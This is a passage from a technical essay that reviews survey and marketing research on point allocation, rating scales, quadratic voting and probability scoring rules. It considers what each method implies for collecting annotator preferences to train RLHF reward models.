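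In a sample of 41, the rise from 57% to 72% is about six managers. If the interval estimates corrected six predictions and introduced no new errors, chance would produce a result at least that lopsided about 3% of the time. If they corrected nine and introduced three new errors, the figure would be about 15%. The difference between interval and ratio estimates is less than one manager, so the study can't show which equation predicts better.

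Predicting a first preference also tests only the order of the options. An estimate can put the right option first and still get the gaps between options badly wrong, and RLHF depends on those gaps. Hauser and Shugan had only 16 answers per manager to predict from, so ties were likely. A reward model pools thousands of pairs and rarely gives two responses exactly the same reward. I expect any similar benefit for reward models to be a reduction in noise that shrinks as the dataset grows.

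### Forecasting purchases

Marketing researchers have also used point splits to predict what people buy. *Pre-test market evaluation of new packaged goods* (Silk and Urban, 1976) proposed a way to forecast sales of a new product before its maker pays for a test market. In the version they published in 1978, people divided points between the two brands in each pair. Collewet and Koster note that Silk and Urban used Torgerson's ratio model to convert the answers into preference values.

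A value isn't yet a forecast, because someone who likes A three times as much as B may buy A three times out of four or nearly always. Silk and Urban's model deals with this by adding an exponent. If $V_j$ is the value a person gives brand $j$, the probability of buying it is

$$P_j = \frac{V_j^{\,b}}{\sum_k V_k^{\,b}},$$

and the forecaster estimates $b$ from purchases. With $b = 1$, a 75 to 25 split predicts that the person will choose A over B 75% of the time. With $b = 2$ the prediction is 90%, and with $b = 0.5$ it is 63%. In reward terms, the gap is $b$ times the log-odds of the split.

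A developer could use this step by collecting both splits and ordinary choices on some pairs and estimating $b$ from them. This would correct for a tendency, shared across annotators, to exaggerate or understate. But it would tie the reward to choice probabilities, so an annotator's report that an overdose matters more than clumsy prose would count only as far as it predicted choices.

A consulting firm applied the forecasting system, called ASSESSOR, to 450 new products over a decade, according to *The ASSESSOR Pre-Test Market Evaluation System* (1983), whose authors include the system's developers. A study the paper cites found that ASSESSOR cut the failure rate of new products in test markets by almost half. However, according to Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, the system combines survey answers with simulated shopping and managers' judgment, and has a second model based on trial and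 repeat purchases. Its record suggests that constant-sum answers are useful in practice, but doesn't show that they forecast better than simple choices would have.

### Direct rating is steadier

The evidence against point allocation comes mostly from research on importance weights, the numbers people give to attributes such as price or safety when they evaluate options. People can assign these weights by dividing 100 points among the attributes (point allocation) or by scoring each attribute on a fixed scale (direct rating). Doyle, Green and Bottomley (1997), in *Judging Relative Importance*, concluded that the two methods are not equivalent, although they seem to elicit the same information.

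One difference is in the profile of the weights, meaning how quickly they fall from the most important attribute to the least. Part of this may be simple arithmetic. Imagine people with no opinions who answer at random about five attributes. If each rating is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the sorted ratings are evenly spaced on average. If every way of dividing 100 points is equally likely, the sorted points fall much faster at the top:

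| Rank | Random ratings, rescaled to total 100 | Random division of 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 46 |
| 2 | 27 | 26 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 |

The top attribute gets 5 times as much as the bottom one in the first column and about 11 times as much in the second. A developer who converted these averages into log-odds would get a gap of 1.6 from the ratings and 2.4 from the points, even though the answers reflect no preferences. Real respondents don't answer at random, but the example shows that a steep profile doesn't necessarily indicate strong opinions.

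Direct rating was also more reliable than point allocation when Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000) asked people the same questions twice. Bottomley and Doyle (2001), in *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods*, then tested direct rating against two methods that ask for relative judgments without a fixed total. In Max100, people give the most important attribute 100 and rate the others relative to it. In Min10, they give the least important attribute 10 and work upwards.

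The researchers used each person's two sets of weights to simulate choices between options with several attributes. The two sets led to the same choice 91% of the time with Max100, 87% with direct rating and 75% with Min10. People preferred Max100 and direct rating to Min10.

The Max100 result suggests that point allocation may be unreliable because of its fixed total, not because it asks for relative judgments. Someone who decides, when asked again, that safety deserves 10 more points has to take them from other attributes, and may take them from different ones each time. With Max100, they can change one number and leave the rest alone. For reward modelling, giving the best response 100 and scoring the others against it might therefore be a better way to collect ratios among several responses than dividing a fixed budget.

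Reliable answers can still be wrong, and importance weights have no correct values to check them against. In *Comparing the validity of numerical judgements elicited by direct rating*, Bottomley and Doyle (2013) therefore asked people to judge the lengths of lines in bar charts, which can be measured. One method was to divide 100 points among the lines. The other was to rate each line on a fixed scale, after which the researchers rescaled the ratings to total 100. With direct rating, people agreed more closely with each other and their individual answers were more accurate. But when the researchers combined individual answers into group estimates, the two methods were equally accurate.

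One would expect that pattern if point allocation mainly adds individual noise, which averaging removes. This is moderately good news for reward modelling, where training pools many judgments. However, the experiment's group estimates combined many people's judgments of the same lines, whereas a reward model mostly pools judgments of similar pairs, so some of the noise may remain.

Bottomley and Doyle also tried to correct the answers using what they already knew about each method's bias. This improved the direct ratings but not the point allocations. Developers therefore may not be able to fix biased splits with a standard correction, although a correction that fails for line lengths might work for other judgments.

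### Individuals and groups in a health study

van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2014), in *Does technique matter*, found a similar contrast between individuals and groups. They asked 60 Dutch and Canadian students how much 14 criteria, such as disease severity and cost-effectiveness, should count when a health system decides whether to pay for a treatment. Every student rated the criteria from 1 to 5 and also used one other technique. The 15 students in the point-allocation group ranked the criteria as well.

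The group's average weights from point allocation had a correlation of 0.83 with those from the rating scale. When the researchers used the weights to value a treatment, its average value was 45.5% of the maximum with point allocation and 45.7% with ratings. But within individual students, the average correlation between the two sets of weights was only 0.50.

Point allocation probably didn't cause most of that disagreement. Another 15 students used the rating scale twice, once with all the criteria in one list and once with them grouped by category, and their two sets of weights correlated at only 0.53. Most of these students had presumably never thought about reimbursement policy, and van Til and colleagues suggest that they may have formed their preferences while answering.

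With the grouped criteria, a student's highest and lowest weights differed by an average of 10.0 percentage points under point allocation and 6.4 under ratings. This fits the steeper profile in the random example, but having only five possible answers also limits how far apart ratings can be. The spread was largest, at 15.6 percentage points, when students compared criteria two at a time on a scale that ran up to 9 in either direction.

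Students who allocated points after using the rating scale gave flatter weights than students who allocated points first. If annotators' splits also flatten during a long session, a reward model would learn smaller gaps from later prompts. Randomising the order of prompts would at least prevent this from affecting one topic more than another.

### Dividing a health budget or choosing one programme

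For reward modelling, comparing splits with choices is more relevant than comparing them with ratings. Skedgel, Wailoo and Akehurst (2013) compared splits with choices in *Choosing vs. allocating*, using online volunteers from a British university and from a university and health authority in Canada. The volunteers imagined deciding how to spend a health budget on two programmes. They saw six attributes of each programme, including the patients' age, their health with and without treatment, and how many patients it could treat. They also saw the total gain in quality-adjusted life years, which weight time lived by health.

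The researchers randomly assigned 40% of the volunteers to choose one programme and 60% to divide the budget with a slider. They made the slider group larger because they expected more people to drop out of it, and a significantly smaller share of that group finished. Among those who finished, about the same proportion in each group found the questionnaire difficult. This doesn't show that the two tasks were equally hard, because the people who struggled most may have dropped out.

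Each questionnaire repeated one question with the programmes in reverse order. People who chose a programme were more consistent than people who divided the budget. But the two groups saw different pairs of programmes, including the repeated pair. If the repeated pair in the budget questionnaire was more evenly matched, people would have changed their minds more often whatever the format.

The scoring also favoured choices. Someone who split the budget 50 to 50 and later 55 to 45 counted as inconsistent, while people in the choice group couldn't answer "equal". If people answered at random, repeated choices would count as consistent half the time, but repeated splits would do so only 36% of the time if one in five was equal and the rest favoured each side equally often. A fairer test would measure how far the second split was from the first.

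The most important result for reward modelling is that the order of importance of the attributes differed between the two formats, although health after treatment came first in both. The number of patients treated was important when people divided the budget but had no significant effect when they chose. Skedgel and colleagues suggest that this may be a "prominence effect", in which people let the most important attribute decide a choice but pay more attention to the others when they answer with a quantity.

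If that explanation is right, the format changes the learned reward as well as the noise in it. A reward model trained on choices might reward almost nothing but factual accuracy, while one trained on point allocations would also give some weight to tone or length.

The finding could have a less interesting explanation. The two groups saw different pairs, and the slider may have drawn attention to the number of patients, because that number changed on the screen as people moved it. Skedgel and colleagues also weren't mainly trying to estimate preferences. The finding is a reason to run the comparison with randomly chosen groups of annotators who see the same pairs of responses, but not yet a reason to prefer splits.

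Health budgets also differ from response quality because people may want to divide them fairly among patients. In the slider task, a programme that received 25% of the budget treated 25% of its patients. Someone who thought programme A was much better might still give B some money so that its patients weren't left with nothing. Skedgel and Regier (2015), in *Constant-Sum Paired Comparisons for Eliciting Stated Preferences*, explain that researchers assume the relative allocation reflects the importance people attach to the attributes, but with patients it may also reflect fairness. Skedgel and colleagues see avoiding all-or-nothing allocations as an advantage of splits, but fairness gives a rater no reason to award points to the worse of two explanations of tides.

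### Two options or fourteen

The number of options affects how much work the task takes and how precise the answers can be. The last column below shows how far rounding to the nearest 5 can move an answer, relative to the average number of points per option:

| Options | Pairs to compare | Average points per option | Largest rounding error, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 5% |
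| 5 | 10 | 20 | 13% |
| 9 | 36 | 11 | 23% |
| 14 | 91 | 7 | 35% |

Dividing points among all the options at once takes far fewer questions than comparing them in pairs. Huber and Holbrook (1982) describe the number of comparisons as a major weakness of graded pairs, because the comparisons take respondents time and effort. But a single allocation is hard when there are many options. van Til and colleagues thought that dividing 100 points among 14 criteria would be too demanding, so they arranged the criteria in a hierarchy. In such a scheme, people divide points among categories and then within each category. If a category gets 40% of the points and a criterion gets half of that category's points, the criterion's final weight is 20%.

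The students seem to have managed this well enough, since 69% said they preferred ranking with point allocation to the rating scale. Responses to a prompt don't come in natural categories, though, so annotators wouldn't have categories to help them with a long list.

More options also make it easier to get the total wrong. *An empirical approach to selecting community-based alcohol interventions* rescaled budget allocations that added up to between 95% and 105% and excluded those with larger errors. *How Stable Are Individual Preferences for Health Expenditure in Germany?*, which surveyed people about 14 groups of diseases, rescaled the totals to 100 and replaced blank answers with zeros.

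Rescaling preserves the ratios people wrote down, which may not be the ones they intended. Suppose someone gives three responses 60, 25 and 10 points, for a total of 95 instead of 100. Rescaling leaves the first response with six times as many points as the third. If the missing 5 points belonged to the third response, the intended ratio was four to one, and the log-odds gap should be 1.39 rather than 1.79. Treating a blank as zero is worse, because it makes the log-odds gap infinite when the person may just have skipped the question.

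A slider for two options always produces a valid total. Software can enforce the total for longer lists too, but then people have to correct their own arithmetic and may do it by changing whichever number is easiest to change.

There is less evidence about accuracy. The two comparisons that Collewet and Koster cite found no systematic difference, so the number of options probably doesn't bias answers much, but adding options could still make them noisier. For reward modelling, I think two-option splits are safer, mainly because they avoid the arithmetic and lose less precision to rounding.

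### What changes with long texts

Almost all the items in these experiments, such as a brand, a line or a short list of attributes, were quick to take in. Reading two long responses can take several minutes, so the few extra seconds needed to split points between them would add proportionally little work. The higher dropout that Skedgel and colleagues found may therefore be less of a problem for paid annotators. Splitting points among nine long responses would probably add a lot of work, because people would have to remember or reread all of them while moving points around.

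Survey respondents are also shown the relevant attributes, whereas an annotator has to find the error first. Suppose annotators who notice a dangerous dose split the points 98 to 2 in favour of the safe response, but one in five misses it and gives the safe response only 40 points because the dangerous one reads better. The safe response's average falls to about 86 points, and the reward gap learned from soft labels falls from 3.9 to 1.8. Annotators could fix this by reading more carefully, but not by using a finer answer scale.

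The reliability findings probably carry over to long texts, since nothing about them makes it easier to allocate points consistently. If anything, I'd expect repeated allocations to vary more, because people can notice different things each time they read. The line-length results are a weaker guide to judgments of response quality. Researchers can find errors in a group's average length judgment by comparing it with the true length, but they have no comparable check for response quality. A thousand annotators could all exaggerate the differences between responses in the same way, and their average would still look stable.

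## Survey experiments: quadratic voting against ratings and linear budgets

When a judgment has no correct value, researchers can partly check it against behaviour. For example, they can see whether someone who reports caring a great deal about gun control gives money to the cause. Experiments on quadratic voting have used such checks to compare budgets with ratings. In most of them, people spread one budget over several policies or charities, so the results apply mainly to budgets shared across prompts, and only loosely to splitting points between two responses.

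### What a budget does to the answers

Quarfoot and colleagues randomly assigned registered American voters to one of three surveys about the same ten policy proposals. In the first, 1,095 people rated the proposals on a seven-point scale. In the second, 1,048 people voted for or against them with 100 credits under quadratic pricing, so votes on each proposal could range from −10 to 10. In the third, 1,055 people did both, starting with the ratings.

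Unlike votes, ratings piled up at the ends of the scale. Skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, was closer to zero with votes than with ratings for eight of the ten proposals. For background checks on gun buyers, it was −1.61 with ratings and −0.31 with votes. Quarfoot and colleagues count these more balanced, roughly bell-shaped distributions as an advantage of quadratic voting.

That shape alone is not evidence of better measurement, because the budget would tend to produce it whatever people thought. Nobody has enough credits for extreme votes on many proposals. If people had no opinions, and all combinations of votes that use exactly 100 credits were equally likely, including fractional votes, their votes on any one proposal would be symmetric around zero and nearly bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 3.2. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve, would be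 −0.5, compared with −1.25 for random answers on a seven-point scale.

The evidence on effort is also ambiguous. People spent an average of 132 seconds voting and 102 seconds rating, and the voters also watched a 90-second introduction. They made about five revisions when voting and one when rating, which Quarfoot and colleagues take as a sign of thoughtfulness. But 3.5 of the five revisions made a vote stronger and only 1.3 made one weaker, which suggests that many people were spending leftover credits rather than rethinking their priorities. The software also counted a revision when someone paused for two seconds between votes on the same proposal, which can't happen with a rating because it takes a single click.

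Leftover credits may also explain an unexpected dip in the number of people who cast zero votes on a proposal. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some people bought a vote on issues where they had meant to stay neutral. Quadratic pricing makes this tempting because six leftover credits can't raise a vote from 3 to 4, which costs 7, but they can buy a first vote on six neutral proposals. An annotator who did the same would turn ties into slight preferences. If those votes tended to go to the longer or more polished response, a reward model would learn to reward length or polish even though annotators didn't care about it. Quarfoot and colleagues suggest selling fractions of votes or letting people save credits for later.

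### Whether the answers predict behaviour

At the end of the survey, people ticked the issues on which they wanted information about taking action. Strong supporters of a proposal ticked its issue 42.3% of the time under ratings and 42.8% under quadratic voting, where three or more votes in favour counted as strong support. People who had cast four or more votes in favour were more likely to tick the issue than people who had cast three, a difference the rating scale could not show because it put all strong supporters in one category. The results for strong opponents were similar.

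This is a weak test, because people could tick every issue without giving anything up. They had also just stated their opinions and may have wanted to seem consistent. Several of the researchers worked for the company that built the voting software.

*I Can Show What I Really Like* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk that tested how closely quadratic votes and ratings matched the amounts people said they would donate. Participants gave their views on societal causes in one experiment and on aspects of watching a video in the other. They then stated how much of a \$35 lottery prize they would donate to each option if they won. Quadratic votes matched the donations significantly better than ratings did, with a medium to high effect size, provided people had enough credits. The Crowd Dynamics Lab, the group behind the study, reports that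 medium and large credit budgets worked better than small ones.

Small budgets may do worse partly because votes must be whole numbers. To express values in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, someone needs 16 + 4 + 1 = 21 credits. With 9 credits, a person who maximises the total benefit would cast 2, 2 and 1 votes, which makes the first two options look equally valuable. Under linear pricing, 7 credits would be enough to express the exact ratio.

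The donation test may favour budgets in general, because dividing \$35 among causes is close to a constant-sum task. That isn't necessarily a flaw, since training a language model also involves trade-offs. Donations are also an imperfect measure of importance, because someone might consider medical research the most important cause and still give to a smaller charity that needs the money more.

### A cheap rival to the budget

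The comparisons so far pit a budget against plain ratings. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who Cares?*, added a third format. They surveyed 3,551 Americans about ten policies and randomly gave each person one of these:

- a seven-point rating of each policy;
- the same rating, followed by a five-point question about how important the issue was to them personally;
- quadratic voting with 100 credits.

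For the second format, they multiplied the rating by the importance score, so strong support scores 3 × 5 = 15 for an extremely important policy and 3 for an unimportant one.

People could then donate part of a possible \$100 prize to a group for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them answered a second survey, in which they could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also take money back from another participant, who they were told had donated in favour of immigration and against gun control.

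To compare formats, Cavaillé and colleagues put the lowest answer at 0 and the highest at 1 and estimated how much behaviour changed from one end to the other. The table shows how much larger that change was than with plain ratings, in standard deviations of the behaviour, with standard errors in brackets:

| Behaviour | Quadratic voting | Ratings plus importance |
|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | 0.59 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.10) |
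| Donation on immigration | 0.37 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.10) |
| Letter on the minimum wage | 0.03 (0.24) | 0.08 (0.19) |
| Letter on abortion | 0.68 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.17) |
| Money taken back, in dollars | 0.46 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.33) |
| Money taken back, as a share | 0.98 (0.37) | 0.38 (0.33) |

For gun-control donations, the gain is about \$20 for quadratic voting and \$7 for the importance question. Quadratic voting has the larger gain in five of the six rows, but its lead over ratings plus importance is clear only for gun-control donations. Across the behaviours in the second survey, that lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

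The size of these gains also depends on where each scale ends. Few people cast more than seven votes on an issue, so Cavaillé and colleagues treated seven as the maximum. Seven votes use 49 credits, nearly half the budget, while the top rating requires giving up nothing. The quadratic estimate therefore compares people who would give up much of their budget to support opposite sides, while the ratings estimate compares the large groups who picked either end. Using ten votes as the maximum would have made the estimated change about 43% larger from the same answers.

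A developer can rescale rewards by changing $\beta$ in the RLHF objective, so the scale of the answers matters less than how closely they track the behaviour. The evidence for quadratic voting is weaker on this point. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that noise grew along with the signal, which left the ratio between them "somewhat stable".

The study also has evidence that doesn't depend on the ends of the scale. Most respondents strongly favoured equal pay for women, so their ratings barely differed. With quadratic voting, the share of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes in favour. This result is harder to attribute to respondents wanting to seem consistent, since a survey answer can't change someone's gender. Women were also more likely to be in the highest category of ratings plus importance, but the pattern was less regular.

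In reward modelling, the importance question might be "How much does it matter that the assistant gets this right?" A strong preference for the safe dose, rated extremely important, would score 15, while a strong but unimportant preference for the smoother explanation of tides would score 3. This separates certainty about which response is better from the stakes, without requiring annotators to compare each item with the rest of the batch. A wrong date therefore doesn't lose credits because the batch happens to include an overdose.

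The drawbacks are that annotators can call every prompt important and that the scores can't express very large differences. In this example, the overdose counts five times as much as the prose, compared with 19 times when an annotator splits the credits 95 to 5. Multiplying the two answers is also only a convention, and it gives a strong preference on an unimportant prompt the same score as a slight preference on a moderately important one.

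The importance question was easier on respondents. About 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1% for the other surveys. Excluding a 90-second video explaining the credits, quadratic voting took about as long as ratings plus importance. Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that ratings plus importance may be enough for less politicised issues, while quadratic voting is more useful where party loyalty pushes people towards extreme answers. Most differences between a language model's responses have little to do with party loyalty, so the importance question is the natural first alternative to test against a budget.

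A field trial in Brisbane found no benefit from quadratic voting, but it was too small to rule one out. Bassetti, Chen and Dias, in *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, randomly assigned suburbs to ratings or quadratic voting and sent summaries of residents' answers to city councillors. The councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally closely in both groups, with slopes of 0.71 for ratings and 0.74 for quadratic voting. The city has only 27 councillors, and they may vote with their party regardless of survey results. The trial tested whether a different kind of report changes councillors' decisions, which could stay the same even if quadratic voting produced more accurate answers.

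### Linear prices with a budget

Unlike ratings, quadratic voting gives respondents a fixed budget, and each further vote on an item uses more of it than the last. An ordinary constant-sum question only fixes the budget. If the budget alone explains why quadratic voting matches behaviour better than ratings do, developers can use the simpler constant-sum format.

The Crowd Dynamics Lab ran a third experiment to separate the effects of the budget and the quadratic cost. In one version, people had a budget but every vote cost the same. In another, costs were quadratic but spending was unlimited. Neither version matched donations significantly better than ratings did. The lab concluded that quadratic surveys need both features, but described the results as preliminary.

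The first version counts against linear budgets shared across prompts. It is also surprising, because linear voting, in which each vote takes the same number of credits, resembles dividing a \$35 prize more closely than quadratic voting does. If quadratic voting had done well only because the test also involved dividing a budget, linear voting should have done well too.

One possible explanation is that linear pricing gives people a reason to put all their credits on the most valuable option. Quarfoot and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear constraints limited people to one or two key issues. But when researchers asked the Dutch and Canadian students to divide points among health criteria by importance, the students spread them widely. The instructions may therefore matter as much as the pricing rule.

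Failing to find a difference between linear budgets and ratings also doesn't show that linear budgets are no better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that quadratic voting improves the match with donations over ratings by 0.5 standard deviations and linear voting by 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the first gain is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for linear voting runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so it includes both no benefit and a benefit larger than the estimate for quadratic voting. If all the groups are the same size, the difference of 0.2 between the two voting formats also has a standard error of 0.2, so chance could easily produce it.

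To show that linear budgets are no better than ratings, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Showing that quadratic voting is better than linear budgets would require comparing the two directly.

Quadratic prices without a budget are less relevant here. When people can spend as much as they like, the price doesn't limit their answers, so they would probably behave much like people giving ratings.

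*Budget, Cost, or Both?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the lab's later, full paper on the question, so the preliminary summary shouldn't be treated as final. It analyses the direction of people's answers separately from their intensity. That distinction would be useful in reward modelling, since a linear budget might identify the better response as reliably as a quadratic one and still distort how much the difference matters. Cavaillé and colleagues also call for tests of linear pricing, and offer survey software that lets researchers change the price rule and the number of credits.

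Asking each person to answer under several prices would reveal more than a single allocation. In *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024), people first answered freely on two scales from 0 to 10. They then answered 19 more times under linear budgets with different prices, using linked sliders that kept them within budget. Researchers can use such data to see how someone trades one priority for another as prices change, and compare this with their free answer. Nineteen extra questions would be far too many for every prompt, but asking them on a small sample could help a developer learn whether annotators treat credits as something to spend or as a report of importance.

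### The work of dividing credits

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Organize, Then Vote*, studied how hard people find quadratic surveys. They analysed 40 people, who voted on either 6 or 24 societal issues. Half used an ordinary list. The other half first sorted the issues into positive, neutral and negative groups and then voted on the sorted list. Afterwards, everyone completed a standard workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100:

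| Interface | 6 issues | 24 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list | 43.2 | 34.6 |
| Sort first, then vote | 35.4 | 42.0 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Each group had only ten people and scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 18, so the study would usually have missed a difference of less than about 17 points. It therefore can't show that 24 issues are as easy as 6.

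The lower average workload for the long ordinary list may even be a bad sign, because people can reduce their workload by thinking less. In interviews, 11 of the 20 people who used an ordinary list described settling for a good enough answer, compared with 3 of the 20 who sorted first. One said that an issue would probably have received many more votes if it had appeared first. Randomising the order within each batch would stop this habit from consistently favouring particular prompts, but the habit would still add noise.

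Of the 40 people, 39 found it demanding to work out their own preferences, and ten mentioned difficulty keeping track of their remaining credits. Linear pricing would simplify the arithmetic, but people would still have to track their credits. Wellings and colleagues (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, compared displays of assigned and remaining tokens in a linear voting system, and expected their findings to apply to quadratic voting with some extra explanation.

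In the long list, people who sorted the issues first moved about nine fewer positions while adjusting their votes on each issue than people given an ordinary list. They spent more time per issue but made most of their changes close to the previous one. They also talked more about broad priorities and less about finding the right number of votes.

All 24 issues fitted on a tall 32-inch monitor because each needed only a short description. A batch of 24 prompts with two 300-word responses each would contain 14,400 words, or about an hour of reading at 240 words per minute. No annotator could keep all of that in view while dividing credits. A developer could instead have annotators choose the better response to each prompt and write a short note on what it improves, such as "corrects a dangerous dose" or "reads more smoothly". The annotators could then divide their credits among the notes. The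 task would then be much more like those in these experiments, although the credits would depend on how well each note described the difference.

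## Probability elicitation: calibration, rounding and the answer 50

A question about probability is a constant-sum question in which every point has a fixed meaning. If exactly one of two things will happen, their chances add up to 100%, so someone who gives one 80 has to give the other 20. Some surveys use physical objects as the points. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes a survey in India that gave people ten beans and asked them to put some on a plate to show how likely they were to live to a certain age. Each bean stood for a 10% chance, so an empty plate meant the person was sure they wouldn't live that long.

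A probability question gives its numbers a unit by naming an event, such as "a pharmacist would call the first dose safe" or "you would choose the first explanation", whereas credits for importance have no such unit. However, probabilities don't measure intensity.

### Choice probabilities instead of choices

In *Using Elicited Choice Probabilities to Estimate Random Utility Models*, Blass, Lach and Manski (2010) studied how much people in Israel value a reliable electricity supply. Surveys of this kind usually ask people which of several described options they would choose. Blass and colleagues instead asked for the chance of choosing each option, so that people could express doubt about details the descriptions left out.

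The analysis is a regression on log-odds. In Collewet and Koster's notation, person $n$ gives option $j$ the probability $q_{nj}$, and the researcher compares it with a reference option, numbered 1:

$$\ln\frac{q_{nj}}{q_{n1}} = (X_{nj} - X_{n1})\,\beta_n + u_{nj}.$$

Here $X$ lists the features of an option, such as the number of power cuts and the size of the bill, $\beta_n$ holds the weight that person gives to each feature, and $u$ is the error in the answer. If one fewer power cut raises the log-odds by 0.2 and an extra dollar on the bill lowers them by 0.05, the person would pay about \$4 to avoid a power cut. A language model's responses have no price, so the log-odds between them can't be converted into money this way.

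Answers of 0 and 100 have infinite log-odds. Blass and colleagues recommend median regression for such answers, which minimises absolute errors instead of squared ones, because its result hardly depends on the values the researcher substitutes for them. Suppose five annotators give the better response 60, 75, 90, 95 and 100 points. If the researcher replaces the 100 with 99.99 instead of 99, the mean log-odds rise from 2.25 to 3.17, while the median stays at 2.20.

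A developer could train a reward model the same way, with the loss $\left|d - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right|$, where $d$ is the reward gap and $q$ the share of points. The gradient with respect to $d$ is always 1 or −1, so while the gap is still small, an answer of 100 increases it no faster than an answer of 95.

Using the median has two weaknesses. If more than half the annotators write 100, as they might for the overdose, the median is infinite too. The median can also hide disagreement from a minority. If 60% of annotators write 90 and 40% write 10, the median gives a gap of 2.20, while averaging the points gives 58 to 42 and a gap of 0.32.

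Collewet and Koster list later uses of the method, including studies of political candidates, jobs and migration. In all of these, people would learn much more before making the real decision. An annotator who can see both responses has less left to learn, and what remains depends on their expertise. An annotator who doesn't know which dose is safe might write 60, then look it up and write 100. The log-odds would go from 0.41 to infinity, even though the annotator cared just as much about safety before looking it up.

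### Paying for honest probabilities

One advantage of probabilities over other point splits is that a developer can sometimes pay people to report them honestly. A scoring rule sets the payment based on the reported probability and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if an honest report gives the highest expected payment.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the best-known example, the quadratic score, for weather forecasts in 1950. In one version, a person who reports the probability $q$ receives $1-(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $1-q^2$ if it doesn't. If they really believe the probability is $p$, they expect to receive

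$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] + (1-p)\left[1-q^2\right] = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

Both sides expand to $1 - p + 2pq - q^2$. Only the last term on the right depends on the report $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$ and negative otherwise, so respondents do best by reporting their true probability $p$.

A simpler rule, which gives the person $q$ if the event happens and $1-q$ if it doesn't, would encourage exaggeration. Someone who believes the event is 75% likely would expect 0.625 from reporting 75% but 0.75 from reporting 100%. As with linear prices for votes, the best strategy is to put everything on the favourite.

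However, the quadratic score gives only a weak incentive for honesty. With a maximum bonus of \$1 per question, someone who believes 75 but reports 85 loses one cent on average. The proof also assumes that people care only about the average payment. Reporting 50 pays 75 cents whatever happens, while an honest 75 pays either 94 or 44 cents, averaging 81. Someone who dislikes risk may therefore report 50 even when they believe 75.

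A bigger limitation for reward modelling is that scoring a probability requires an outcome to check it against. A pharmacist can say which dose of paracetamol is safe, but no later event shows which of two correct explanations of tides is better. The developer could ask annotators how likely they are to pick the first explanation next week, then show them the pair again, but annotators can answer 100% and then pick the first explanation just to match their forecast.

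### Predicting other annotators

Annotators have less control over other people's choices than over their own, so a developer can ask each annotator how many out of 100 colleagues would choose the first response, and score the answer against the choice of a colleague picked at random. The proof still holds, but $p$ is now the annotator's probability that this colleague chooses the first response.

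For matters of taste, asking annotators to predict other people's choices suits a developer who wants win rates, but it doesn't record the annotators' own preferences. If annotators share a wrong idea of what other people like, collecting more predictions won't correct it. Asking annotators for their own choices as well would reveal the mistake, for instance if they predict on average that 70% of people will choose the first response but only 55% of them choose it themselves.

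On matters of fact, the payment can encourage a harmful answer. Suppose a nurse annotating the responses notices that the more fluent one contains an overdose, and she expects 80% of the other annotators to miss it. The quadratic score pays her most for giving the safe response 20 points. Used as a soft label, that answer produces a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of the dangerous response. Asking her to predict the answers of 100 pharmacists would avoid this, but the developer would need answers from some pharmacists to score her against.

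Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked people labelling images to consider how 100 crowd workers would respond. They compare this to Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004), which asks people for their own answer and their prediction of other people's answers. It pays more for answers that are more common than people predicted. Under that rule, the nurse does better by reporting the overdose. If 20% of the annotators notice it and the rest expect almost nobody to object, her answer is more common than predicted.

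### An annotator's calibration and a reward model's

An annotator is calibrated if the first response wins 80% of the time when they write 80. What counts as winning depends on the event in the question. A reward model is calibrated if people choose the first response 80% of the time when the model gives a gap of 1.39. An annotator can be calibrated when the reward model is not, and the reverse is also possible.

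Pairwise choices are an extreme case because each one, read as a probability, is either 100% or 0%, which is far too confident when a quarter of people disagree. A reward model trained on many such choices can still learn to predict 75%, because the Bradley–Terry loss scores the model's prediction against each person's choice using the logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper.

With soft labels, the annotator's split takes the place of the outcome. If annotators exaggerate, the reward model will look calibrated when tested on held-out splits but overconfident when tested on choices. Developers who train on point splits should therefore also hold out some ordinary choices for testing.

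Calibrated answers can also be uninformative. If the form shuffles the order of the responses, an annotator who writes 50 every time is perfectly calibrated, but a reward model can learn nothing from those answers.

Rescaling all the rewards to fit the set-aside choices, as Silk and Urban's exponent did for purchases, is enough only if annotators distort the log-odds by the same factor on every pair. Most of the habits that survey researchers have documented distort some pairs more than others.

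### What an answer of 50 means

Surveys that ask about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, have received suspiciously many answers of exactly 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, argued that some people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", an expression for having no idea. In their two studies, the excess appeared when people could write any number and vanished when they answered on a scale with explicit options. Asking annotators to type a number from 0 to 100 uses the same kind of format that caused the excess.

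An answer of 50 seriously overestimates the chance of a rare disease, but it is reasonable when annotators can't tell which of two randomly ordered responses is better, since a guess would be right half the time. These answers still shrink the reward gap when the developer fits a reward to them. Suppose 60 annotators recognise the overdose and give the safe response 95 points, while 40 can't judge and write 50. The average is 77 points, which gives a reward gap of 1.21, compared with 2.94 among those who could judge.

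Pairwise choice has the same problem, since guesses average out to the same result. But point splits at least produce a visible cluster of 50s that the developer can investigate.

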